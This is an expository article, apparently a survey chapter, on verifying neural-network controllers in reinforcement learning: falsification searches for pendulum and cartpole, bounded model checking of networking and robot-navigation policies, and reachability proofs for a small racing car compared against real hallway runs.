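The appendix lists more than 100 proved orbits across all eleven pendulum formulas, counting mirror images separately. Nobody measured what share of starting states leads to the bad runs, so the count does not show how common they are. The deep network's worst run in the training simulator had a return of −426, well below its average, but the search found no stable periodic orbit for it.

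On the cartpole task, the formulas and the 25-neuron network had runs in which the cart raced off the track. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the deep network has periodic orbits, and to their knowledge these were the first such proofs for a deep network controller. The orbits are harmless because the pole stays within about 3.5 degrees of upright. The deep network did much worse when the team halved the time step. The search then found runs with enormous penalties, but the team could not prove that these runs exist.

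Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers admit more bad runs. The number of proofs is poor evidence for this because small controllers are also easier to prove things about. The average returns are better evidence because they need no proofs, and they support the conclusion on both tasks. However, the cause may be imitation rather than size, since the simple controllers were imitations of the deep network. A small network trained directly on the task might behave differently.

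### An airship in unlikely winds

An average can also hide failures that depend on chance events during a run. Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a network they had trained to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind, with the turbulence drawn uniformly at random by the simulator. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew the airship for 30,000 steps without a crash, and the team expected verification to show that it was safe or almost safe.

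The control envelope is based on an earlier proof that models the wind as an adversary, which can produce the worst disturbance within its limits. NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions over large parts of the network's input space. The search took 4.1 hours and confirmed 72 counterexample regions.

The danger appears only after particular sequences of gusts. Suppose a crash requires ten gusts in a row from the most harmful tenth of the range. If each gust is independent, the probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for any given ten steps, so it would almost certainly not happen in 30,000 steps. Real wind can blow the same way for a long time, which could make such a sequence far more likely outdoors. Teuber and colleagues say the flaw went unnoticed because the wind was uniformly random. They do not estimate how often the airship would crash in realistic weather.

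### Can a low score replace a written property?

Searching for low returns partly avoids the need to specify each hazard in advance. Nobody had to specify that the pendulum must not spin forever, because spinning already scores badly. The same kind of search might have found the highway network's stop on an empty road, if the network's reward counted speed, as highway-env's usual reward does.

But a reward is also a written statement of what the designers want, and the search misses whatever it leaves out. On the cartpole task, a runaway cart whose pole leans by 0.01 radians earns cos 0.01 = 0.99995 per step, which is almost full marks. The normal rules end the episode when the cart leaves the track, so the run then stops earning points, but nobody sees what the controller would do next. Cyranka and colleagues therefore switched off that rule and searched with a different penalty:

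p = −cos θ + ½(θ′)² + ½(x′)²

Here θ′ is the pole's angular speed and x′ is the cart's speed. In the training simulator, the worst proved run of one formula had a penalty of about 26,700 over 2,000 steps. (The paper's theorem gives a penalty ten times higher, but its table of individual runs supports the lower number.) If the pole stays nearly still, the lower penalty corresponds to a cart moving at about 5 metres per second. The search could find this run only because the researchers had added a term for the cart's speed.

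### Do toy tasks matter?

The pendulum's state has two numbers and the cartpole's has four. Cyranka and colleagues chose such small systems partly because they make proofs feasible. Results from these systems may be weak evidence about deployed controllers, particularly as the deep networks had the fewest problems. But training can cover two or four dimensions much more densely than the dozens a robot may have, so bad runs in such easy tasks are a reason to expect them in harder ones.

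*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives some evidence from larger tasks. Two common learning algorithms produced stable behaviour on a simulated cartpole, but every deep learning method tested produced chaotic motion on simulated walking and running robots. This only partly answers the objection, because these tasks are also simulations and chaotic motion can still earn high rewards.

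Like any form of falsification, the search cannot show that a controller has no bad runs. Interval arithmetic can do this if it covers a whole region of starting states. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) used it to prove that learned controllers for rotation in a plane reach their goal from whole regions of starting angles. For one controller, the proof covered everything that sampling had suggested was safe except an interval 0.0000014 wide. However, that task has only one dimension, so it is even smaller than the pendulum.

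## Robots that circle and network controllers that fail to respond

A robot that keeps turning left and then right never reaches its target, even though each turn is acceptable on its own. Like the pendulum that spins forever, this failure only shows over several steps, so checking single decisions cannot find it. Two studies co-authored by Guy Katz, the lead author of Reluplex, used a neural network verifier to search for such failures. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) examined three learned controllers, for internet traffic, video streaming and computing jobs, and found that each could violate at least one basic requirement. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) examined 780 policies for steering a small robot. All had a success rate of at least 96% in training, yet 778 could drive into an avoidable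 obstacle or turn on the spot forever.

### Searching for a bad run of k steps

Both teams used bounded model checking, which looks for a run of k states that breaks a requirement. A state here is whatever the network receives as input. The user supplies three conditions. I(x) holds if x is a possible starting state, T(x, x′) holds if the system can move from x to x′ in one step, and B(x) holds if x is a bad state, such as one in which the robot drives into an obstacle. The query is whether any states x₁ to x_k satisfy

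I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(x_(k−1), x_k) and (B(x₁) or … or B(x_k))

Each step depends on the network's output, so the query must include k copies of the network. whiRL, a tool built by Eliyahu and colleagues, combines these copies into one larger network, and the condition T links the output of each copy to the input of the next. whiRL then passes the query to Marabou, the verifier used on the Boeing network. Marabou either returns k concrete states that form a bad run or shows that no bad run of that length exists.

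T usually allows many next states because the environment can respond to an action in different ways. For example, a controller that sends data faster may or may not lose packets. As with an overestimated reachable set, a T that allows too many next states can cause false alarms, but a check that finds no violation is still valid.

Many of these networks take a short history of measurements as input. At each step the newest measurement enters and the oldest drops out, so consecutive inputs share all their other entries. Adding this overlap to T as a constraint rules out many impossible runs and speeds up the search.

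### Proving that a robot never arrives

One bad state is enough to break the requirement "never collide". No finite run can break "eventually arrive" in the same way, because a robot that has not arrived after k steps might still arrive at step k + 1. The query therefore looks for a run that contains no good state and returns to a state it has already visited:

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(x_(k−1), x_k) and (no state is good) and (x_k equals an earlier state)

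Consider a toy robot that can move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. It has three distance sensors, pointing ahead and 30 degrees to either side, with a range of 1 metre. It also knows θ, the number of right turns it would need to face the target. Its network gives each action a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest one:

forward = distance ahead, left = 0.5, right = 2θ

An obstacle stands 0.3 metres ahead, between the robot and the target, and both sides are clear.

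| State | Left sensor | Ahead | Right sensor | θ | Scores: forward, left, right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0 | turn left |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 2 | turn right |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0 | turn left |

The robot turns away from the obstacle, then back towards the target. Both decisions look sensible, but x₃ is identical to x₁, so the network will repeat the same two turns forever. If a good state is one in which the robot moves forward, these three states satisfy the query. Two copies of the network are enough to find the loop because the third state repeats the first.

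In the table, each turn shifts the sensor readings by one place. After the left turn, the right sensor reads 0.3 metres, as the middle sensor did before. Amir and colleagues set the angle between their robot's sensors equal to its turning angle to keep T this simple. They note that this choice does not cause the loops, because robots with other angles can get stuck too.

The argument requires that the obstacles stay still and that the policy always chooses the same action for the same input. It also doesn't cover endless runs that never exactly repeat a state, like the clock hand that advances by an irrational fraction of a turn. If the input includes a counter, no state can repeat. For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues used a weaker query that requires only a long stretch of the run with no good state.

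### Three controllers for computer networks and clusters

Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. After each change of rate, it measures the packets' delay, whether that delay is growing, and how many packets were sent for each one that arrived. Its neural network uses these measurements from the last ten rates to raise, lower or keep the current rate. Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next four seconds of a video, based on recent download times and how much video the viewer's device has buffered. DeepRM assigns waiting jobs to a computing cluster, or waits until resources are free.

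| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: do not keep the same rate forever | no violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually send faster | violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Heavy packet loss: slow down at once | violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Heavy packet loss: eventually slow down | no violation up to k = 8 |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: do not stay at the lowest resolution | violated at every k from 2 to 8 |
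| Pensieve | Slow downloads: do not stay above the lowest resolution | no violation up to k = 8 |
| DeepRM | Cluster half free, five small jobs: do not wait | proved |
| DeepRM | Cluster free, one large job: start it | violated at k = 1 |
| DeepRM | Cluster full, five small jobs: wait | violated at k = 1 |
| DeepRM | Cluster full, five large jobs: wait | violated at k = 1 |

In the Aurora run found at k = 2, no packets are lost and delays stay within 1% of the minimum, but the network keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the lowest possible rate and stays there. In the run at k = 1, at least half of the packets are lost and the network keeps its rate unchanged.

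In a follow-up, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) reached the opposite verdict on the k = 2 failure. They used k-induction (explained in a later section), which extends a bounded result to all time, to prove that Aurora eventually sends faster in excellent conditions and eventually slows down under heavy loss. The first proof rules out two consecutive states in which Aurora fails to raise its rate, which is what the earlier counterexample contains. The two results cannot both be true of the same network under the same conditions. The follow-up describes the earlier attempt as inconclusive and does not explain the difference. The two papers may have used networks from different training runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz trained several versions of Aurora to a similar average reward and found that they responded to packet loss by different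 rules.

Pensieve's failure is less serious but lasts longer. At k = 8 the video is 36 seconds long, and Pensieve requests everything after the first four seconds at the lowest resolution, even though each piece downloads faster than it plays. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward, which heavily penalises pauses in playback. Pensieve avoids pauses by showing low-resolution video, much as the car avoided the event it was penalised for by stopping on an empty road.

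DeepRM tries to start jobs when the cluster has no room for them. Amir, Schapira and Katz later proved that when the queue holds five identical jobs, the network always prefers starting the second one to waiting, however busy the cluster is. The two failures with a full cluster are therefore not rare exceptions. The requirement that DeepRM met also looks less impressive, since a network that never waits will never wait at the wrong moment. (The original paper is inconsistent about which requirement it proved, as its text gives the number of one and describes another. The later proof supports the version in the table.)

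Longer training would probably not have fixed Aurora. Eliyahu and colleagues checked its network after each of seven training episodes. Two requirements had no violations from the first episode on, and the other two were violated every time.

These results apply to modified versions of the controllers, not to the original products. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's tanh functions with ReLUs and retrained it, and made the other two controllers always choose their top-scoring action instead of drawing one at random. They also note that some of the original systems have hand-written rules that override the network.

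### 780 policies for one robot

Amir and colleagues trained their policies for the Turtlebot 3, a research robot less than 20 centimetres across. The robot has to reach a target without a map, using seven distance readings and the target's direction and distance. At each step it moves 5 centimetres forward or turns 30 degrees. Each network has two layers of 16 ReLUs. Training rewarded progress towards the target, with 1 added for arriving and 1 subtracted for a collision.

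The team used three training algorithms. DDQN learns to predict the return from each action, Reinforce directly adjusts the probability of each action, and PPO combines both ideas and limits how far each update can change the policy. For each algorithm, they kept 260 policies, one for each combination of 52 random starting points and five training lengths.

They then checked six properties of every policy. Three concerned collisions with an obstacle ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. These required the policy not to move forward when one sensor detects an obstacle within 18.5 centimetres and all the others have at least 20 centimetres of free space. Moving forward would make the robot hit the obstacle within two steps, so although these checks are open-loop, their counterexamples are close to actual crashes. The other three properties ruled out alternating between right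 and left turns, circling left and circling right. A full circle takes 12 turns of 30 degrees, so each circling query needed 12 copies of the network.

| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that can collide | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Policies that can alternate forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circling queries that found a loop, of those that finished | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| Policies with no violation found | 0 | 0 | 2 |

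The collision queries usually took seconds, while the alternating queries usually took minutes and the circling queries hours. Nearly three in ten of the circling queries did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

The team counted a violation only if the policy preferred the wrong action by a clear margin. For collisions, the margin had to exceed 75% of the margins seen in ordinary runs. A policy could therefore pass while narrowly preferring to drive into an obstacle, so the two that passed have not been fully proven safe.

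Reinforce and PPO normally produce policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, but the team made these policies always take the most likely action. The loops also depend on this change, because a robot whose policy stayed random might break out of some of them.

Amir and colleagues confirmed in experiments on a physical Turtlebot that policies flagged by the verifier did behave badly. The failures are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of the encoding, although the researchers do not report how many policies or situations they tried.

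### Why ordinary tests missed the failures

A success rate of 96% allows some failures, and Amir and colleagues do not say whether these failures included the collisions and loops that the verifier found. In one of their examples, the loop depends on where the obstacles are. A simulated robot alternates between turning right and turning left forever, but when the team adds an obstacle 30 degrees to its left, the robot escapes and reaches the target.

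*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), studies how unsafe inputs are distributed by measuring what share of the input space violates a property. Their tool, ProVe, divides the inputs into boxes and keeps splitting any box that might contain both safe and unsafe inputs. Across thousands of policies for robot navigation and a simpler grid task, they found that unsafe inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary tests are unlikely to reach. These regions moved unpredictably as training continued.

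A gradient attack is a more targeted test, which starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the score of the wrong action. Amir and colleagues ran such an attack on all the collision properties and found 1,421 violations, whereas Marabou found 2,126. They started each attack from a single point, so more starting points would probably have narrowed the difference. The attack also gave a misleading comparison of the algorithms. It found 405 violations for DDQN and 671 for Reinforce, although the true numbers were 765 and 761.

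### Choosing a policy by verification

Training is partly random and producing another policy often takes little compute, so engineers can train many policies, verify them all and keep those that pass, instead of repairing a faulty one. When all the candidates do well in tests, their scores are a poor basis for choosing between them, because the top scorer among 780 may just have been lucky, whereas a proof does not depend on this kind of luck.

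Only two policies passed all six checks, both trained with PPO. To choose between them, Amir and colleagues measured the distance to an obstacle ahead below which each policy would never move forward. They repeatedly halved the range of possible distances, using the verifier each time to check whether the policy could still move forward. One policy could move forward with an obstacle about 0.42 metres away, while the other never did so below 0.88 metres. The first policy is probably more useful, because the second may keep the robot too far from obstacles to reach a target next to one.

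The same checks can help decide when to stop training. Amir and colleagues found 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO in which a policy could not circle at one stage of training but could at a later one. The last policy from a training run is therefore not always the best to keep.

This approach works only if at least one candidate passes, and here only about one in 400 did. Amir and colleagues also checked only for loops in which the robot stays in one place, so a policy that circles a large obstacle forever would pass.

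### The cost of looking further ahead

A verifier may have to check 2ⁿ cases for one network of n ReLUs, and 2^(k·n) cases for k copies of it. The Aurora network has 48 ReLUs. Checking whether it eventually slows down under heavy loss took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9, the query timed out after 24 hours.

Verification time depends on more than network size. Pensieve's network has 384 neurons, eight times as many as Aurora's, yet its queries took only about an hour at k = 8. One likely reason is that the verifier had far fewer possibilities to check, because Pensieve's runs had to start just after the first piece of video, when the history is almost empty, whereas Aurora's could start in any state.

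Finding no violation within k steps does not rule out one at step k + 1. A robot that never alternates between left and right may still turn in a full circle, which a search of two steps cannot detect. For Pensieve, k = 8 covers only a 36-second video, and most videos are longer. The choice of k therefore matters as much as the choice of property. For the robot, k had a natural value because twelve turns complete a circle, but the Aurora team increased k until the search ran out of time.

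### Verified navigation in 2026

Verifying many steps at once is still difficult. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes tools for single decisions as the most mature and the amount of computation required as the main obstacle to checking longer runs. It also notes that no standard set of test problems exists for longer runs, which makes methods hard to compare.

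Loops are harder to verify when a policy has memory, because the robot can respond differently to the same sensor readings. A loop is certain only if the robot's memory repeats as well. A verifier must also work out which memories the robot could have, or it will raise false alarms. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds to estimate how often such policies fail, but does not provide certainty. In a navigation task on an 8 × 8 grid, policies that had performed well in training failed more often in some parts of the grid than in others.

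*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines verification with a training method called VIA. VIA limits the number of steps the robot spends within half a metre of an obstacle in the worst tenth of runs, instead of the average across all runs. After training, a verifier calculates every action the network could choose if its inputs were slightly wrong. The team then simulates nine of those actions for one step and counts the state as safe if none causes a collision. Because this check only samples the actions, the proof covers the range of possible actions but not whether they are all safe.

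| Training method | Collisions | Average cost | States counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no safety limit | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% |
| RCPO, limits average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA, limits worst runs | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

He and colleagues conclude that average cost misses some risks, because RCPO had the lowest average cost but a lower share of safe states than VIA. The TD3 row shows that the share of safe states can mislead too, since TD3 did better than RCPO on this measure but collided almost four times as often. When the team ran the VIA policy on a physical Jackal robot, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8%, while the share of safe states barely changed, at 99.2%. One likely reason is that the measure covers only one step ahead and counts every state in a run equally, including the many where the robot is nowhere near an obstacle.

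## A racing car whose proofs were compared with real driving

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, compared proofs with real driving before He and colleagues tried their navigation policy on a physical robot. They used a racing car one tenth the size of a real one, and their proofs covered whole runs instead of single steps. They trained twelve neural networks to steer the car from 21 laser distance readings, and proved that ten of them would keep it away from the walls of a hallway for seven seconds. Then they tried all twelve in a real hallway with the same dimensions. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with most reflective surfaces covered, but in only 72 with those surfaces uncovered.

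### The car and its model

The car comes from F1/10, a competition for small autonomous racing cars. It can reach 40 miles per hour, but the team fixed the throttle to limit it to about 2.4 metres per second. Each network chose only the steering angle, up to 15 degrees either way, ten times a second. The car's only sensor was a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams spread over 270 degrees. The networks read 21, 41 or 61 of them, with distances capped at 5 metres because the team's lidar was unreliable beyond that.

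The model of the car has four state variables: its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ. If δ is the steering angle, the position and heading change at the rates

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = (v / 0.45) · tan δ

where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. A fourth equation describes how the speed builds up. The lidar model is pure geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a ray makes an angle a with the shortest line to it, the ray reads d / cos a.

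The team used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both train a second network to predict the return from each action, then adjust the steering network to raise that prediction. TD3 trains two predictors, which makes learning more stable. The reward for each step without a crash was 10 − 0.05δ², where δ is the steering angle, and a crash gave −100. The δ² term favours smooth steering, which the team expected to be easier to verify. They dropped it in corners, where it could have trapped training in a poor policy. With δ in degrees, steering at the full 15 degrees would have subtracted 11.25 per step, more than the 10 given for not crashing.

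### Enclosing every possible run

The team wanted to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall if it starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. They used forward reachability, which encloses all the starting states in a set and then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the range of every lidar reading over the current set of states.
2. Pass those ranges through the network to get a range of steering angles.
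3. Pass the states and steering angles through the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible state 0.1 seconds later.
4. Check that the new set stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

Seventy rounds cover seven seconds, enough for the car to take the first corner and drive roughly to the middle of the next hallway.

The tool was Verisig, which Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Verisig*. Programs that enclose the motion of physical systems existed already, but they take differential equations as input. Verisig therefore rewrites the network as differential equations too. To see how this can work for tanh, let g(s) = tanh(s·x). This function starts at 0 when s = 0, changes at the rate

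dg/ds = x · (1 − g²)

and equals tanh x when s = 1. Calculating one layer of the network is then like running a small physical system for one unit of artificial time. An existing program called Flow\* can follow this system and the car in the same way. The method needs smooth functions such as tanh, so the racing networks contain no ReLUs.

### How an enclosure grows into a false alarm

A simple example shows why these enclosures become too large. Suppose a car drives along a straight hallway at a distance of y centimetres from the centre line, with negative values on the left. At each step the controller moves it halfway back to the centre:

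new y = y − 0.5y

The car must stay within 40 centimetres of the centre. It does, because y halves at every step. But simple interval arithmetic, as in the pendulum proofs, treats the two appearances of y in y − 0.5y as independent. If y lies between −10 and 10, the correction 0.5y lies between −5 and 5. The calculation then includes the case where a car at 10 gets the correction for a car at −10, which would move it to 15.

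| Step | True range | Enclosure from the whole range | Enclosure from 9.5 to 10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 9.5 to 10 |
| 1 | −5 to 5 | −15 to 15 | 4.5 to 5.25 |
| 2 | −2.5 to 2.5 | −22.5 to 22.5 | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| 3 | −1.25 to 1.25 | −33.8 to 33.8 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| 4 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −50.6 to 50.6 | −0.7 to 1.9 |

By step 4 the enclosure extends past 40 centimetres, which is a false alarm because every real car is within a centimetre of the centre. Starting from a narrower range postpones the false alarm, as the last column shows, but the enclosure still widens by half at every step. Even the half-centimetre range would cause a false alarm at step 13, and the racing car makes 70 decisions in a run.

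Flow\* reduces the problem by using Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. In the example, we can write the starting position as y = 10s, with s between −1 and 1. The correction is then 5s, and subtracting it leaves exactly 5s, because the polynomial preserves both terms' dependence on the same starting position. The error interval covers only what the polynomial cannot express, although these errors also build up over many steps.

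The lidar makes the enclosures grow faster because a small uncertainty in the car's heading can become a large uncertainty in the network's input. If a wall is half a metre away, a ray at 30 degrees from the shortest line to the wall measures 0.58 metres, and one more degree adds less than a centimetre. A ray at 80 degrees measures 2.88 metres, and one more degree adds 32 centimetres.

Near a corner, a ray might also hit either of two walls. Verisig has to follow each possibility as a separate path, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of rays.

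### Which networks passed

Ivanov and colleagues divided the 20-centimetre starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and ran a separate proof for each. If that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. Seven of the twelve 21-ray networks passed with the widest pieces and three with pieces of 0.2 centimetres. They stopped work on the other two after ten hours on the narrowest pieces.

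For the networks that passed, each piece of a proof took between 1.1 and 6.4 hours on average. The longest proof needed 100 pieces and about 465 hours of computing, though the team could run many pieces at once on an 80-core machine. The steering network accounted for about a tenth of the computing time, and the car and its lidar accounted for the rest.

With 41 rays, the smaller network passed on 98 of 100 pieces, and the team stopped checking the other two after 24 hours. The checks never finished for the larger 41-ray network or for either 61-ray network. The practical limit was about 40 rays, less than 4% of a full scan.

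An unfinished proof is not evidence that the car would crash. Three of the ten successful entries in a preprint of *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) had no proof, two because time ran out and one because the software crashed.

### The same networks in a real hallway

Each network drove the real car ten times in each setting. In the table, "64 × 64" means two layers of 64 neurons, and the third column gives the width of the starting pieces for which the proof succeeded.

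| Algorithm and number | Size | Proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 1 | 64 × 64 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 2 | 64 × 64 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 3 | 64 × 64 | unfinished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 1 | 128 × 128 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 2 | 128 × 128 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 3 | 128 × 128 | unfinished | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 1 | 64 × 64 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
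| TD3 2 | 64 × 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 3 | 64 × 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 1 | 128 × 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 2 | 128 × 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 3 | 128 × 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, the driving mostly matched the proofs, and the verified networks avoided the walls in 90 of 100 runs. The two networks without a proof were safe in 19 of 20 runs, so having a proof did not distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance" in this setting. The two unverified networks may well have been safe in the model too, with enclosures that grew too fast for Verisig to prove it.

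The team blamed the remaining crashes on faulty lidar readings, which had become less common but had not stopped after reflective surfaces were covered. When a lidar beam hits a reflective surface, it can bounce away, and the network then receives a reading that shows open hallway where there is a wall. At top speed, a 90-degree turn at full steering takes just over a second, or about eleven of the network's decisions, so even a few bad scans near a corner could cause a crash.

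When the surfaces were uncovered, a proof was a poor predictor of how a network would drive. One verified network crashed in all ten runs, while others crashed only once. The training algorithm was a better predictor. Networks trained with TD3 drove safely in 50 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for those trained with DDPG.

How easily a proof succeeded may also help predict how safely a network drives. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network needing narrower pieces is more sensitive to small changes in its input. The seven networks that passed with the widest pieces were safe in 74% of uncovered runs, compared with 40% for the other five. However, six of those seven were trained with TD3, and the seventh was safe only twice, so the difference may be due to the algorithm.

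Once the team knew what to look for, they reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five random rays around the corner. They tested four of the networks this way. The network that had been safe in none of its ten uncovered runs was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and the one that had been safe in four was safe in 51%. Two that had been safe in nine were safe in 75% and 83%. But the team could not train a network that coped with missing rays, even after adding noise to the measurements and varying the starting conditions.

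### What the proof covers

None of the crashes contradicts a proof. Each proof shows that the car will stay clear of the walls for seven seconds if it starts in the given range, moves according to the equations and receives the distances that geometry predicts. A reflected ray violates the last condition. The formal model did not match the real world here, unlike in the highway study, where the formal model was correct and the simulator had departed from it.

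Strictly speaking, the proofs do not cover the successful runs either, because they assume no error in the model's predictions. When the team compared real scans with the model, more than 90% of the rays that had not been reflected were within 5 centimetres of the prediction. The networks probably tolerated such small errors, and the 0.3-metre margin left some room for them. This is a reasonable but unproven explanation of the good results.

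The proofs still helped diagnose crashes. They showed that a verified network would not steer into a wall if its sensor readings and the model of the car were accurate, so a crash pointed to an error in one of them.

A proof could cover small sensor errors by letting every reading vary by 5 centimetres, though this would make the enclosures larger. It could also allow any five rays to read 5 metres. Most of these networks would probably fail that check, and they should, since four of them crashed in simulation when rays were missing.

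### Measuring the gap instead

Another approach is to estimate how much a controller's safety changes when its sensor changes. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, including Ivanov, did this for six new networks and the same kind of car in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022). They simulated each network 50,000 times with each of three lidars: the training lidar, which had small random errors; one that lost five random rays for the whole run; and a neural network trained to imitate readings recorded in the real hallway.

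For each run, they measured how far the car fell short of the required distance from the walls at its worst moment. The table gives the value at risk, which is the shortfall in centimetres that about nine in ten runs did not exceed. A negative number means the car stayed farther from the walls than required in those runs.

| Network | Training lidar | Five rays missing | Learned lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
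| 1 (DDPG) | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 2 (TD3) | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 3 (DDPG) | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| 4 (DDPG) | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 (TD3) | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 (TD3) | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

All six networks looked safe with the training lidar and unsafe with the other two. Network 1 had the best result in training conditions and the worst with the learned lidar, so choosing the network that did best in its own simulator would have been a mistake. Results with missing rays were a better guide. Network 4 is a partial exception, but the average shortfall in the worst tenth of its runs with missing rays was already 10.6 centimetres, much worse than the 2.6 in the table suggests.

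The learned lidar only approximates the real one, but for all six networks it led to steering commands closer to those from real readings than the other two lidars did. The team could compare only the first three seconds of each run, before the car reached the corner where reflections matter most.

Cleaveland and colleagues also proved that the risk in a changed system is at most the risk in the original plus a term for how far the two systems' runs drift apart. They tested this by using the results with missing rays to bound the risk with the learned lidar. The bounds were correct but 12 to 21 times as large as the measured values, between 0.8 and 2 metres. They are too loose to show that a car is safe in a hallway, although they identified the two best networks.

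### Reachability with measured errors

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can also supply the error range that a reachability analysis needs. Suppose engineers record the largest sensor error in each of 99 runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If a new run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error will be no greater than the 95th value with a probability of at least 95%. A verifier can then allow for errors up to that size, and its conclusion holds with the same probability.

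In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out that errors depend on where the car is, because lidar rays reflect only in some orientations. They therefore divide the states into regions and calculate a separate error bound for each. On a tenth-scale racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time. The car's perception was learned, but a conventional controller steered it. The guarantee depends on the new runs resembling the recorded ones, so errors measured with the reflective surfaces covered would not give a valid bound for the uncovered hallway.

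Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, treat the equations of motion in the same way. They train a network to predict the next state, bound its errors and analyse the reachable set of the result. If n of N sampled starting states pass the analysis, the probability of a safe run is at least

(n/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

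where α and δ are the allowed probabilities of error in the two statistical steps. In their experiments N was 2,000, α was 0.1 and δ was 0.05. Even if every sampled state passes, the formula then guarantees only about 83%. That is far weaker than a proof from known equations, but it does not require anyone to know the equations. In the drone tasks, two competing training methods also got good safety guarantees, because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

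A monitor can be useful on a real car without any such guarantee. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, a 2026 paper, trains a network to estimate which states still allow a car to avoid a collision, and uses the estimates to override a badly tuned controller. With the override, a small car completed ten laps without a collision, whereas the controller alone caused three collisions in its first lap. The network uses an overhead image of the track because a lidar cannot see around sharp corners.

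### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Developers of closed-loop verifiers have compared their tools in a yearly competition since 2019. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools applied to 12 benchmark problems, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four of those tools on the same problems. The verdicts hardly changed between the two reports. The main progress was in speed. One tool, JuliaReach, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

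The networks in the competition are still small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, whereas the racing car has 21 rays as inputs. Results also vary greatly between tools. For a drone that must reach a set height and stay there, CORA finished its proof in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the range of each uncertain starting variable a hundred times smaller.

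Training can affect verification time more than the choice of tool does. In one problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle using one of two controllers, one trained in the usual way on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. This supports Ivanov and colleagues' decision to reward smooth steering, though they never tested how that reward affected verification.

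In the competition, the verdict on a pendulum controller also depended on the model. Three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into the required range in time, but the fourth, immrax, found a run in which it fails. The first three model the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, whereas immrax models it as reacting continuously. Both verdicts can be right for their models, but only the one from the model whose timing matches the real controller is relevant to it.

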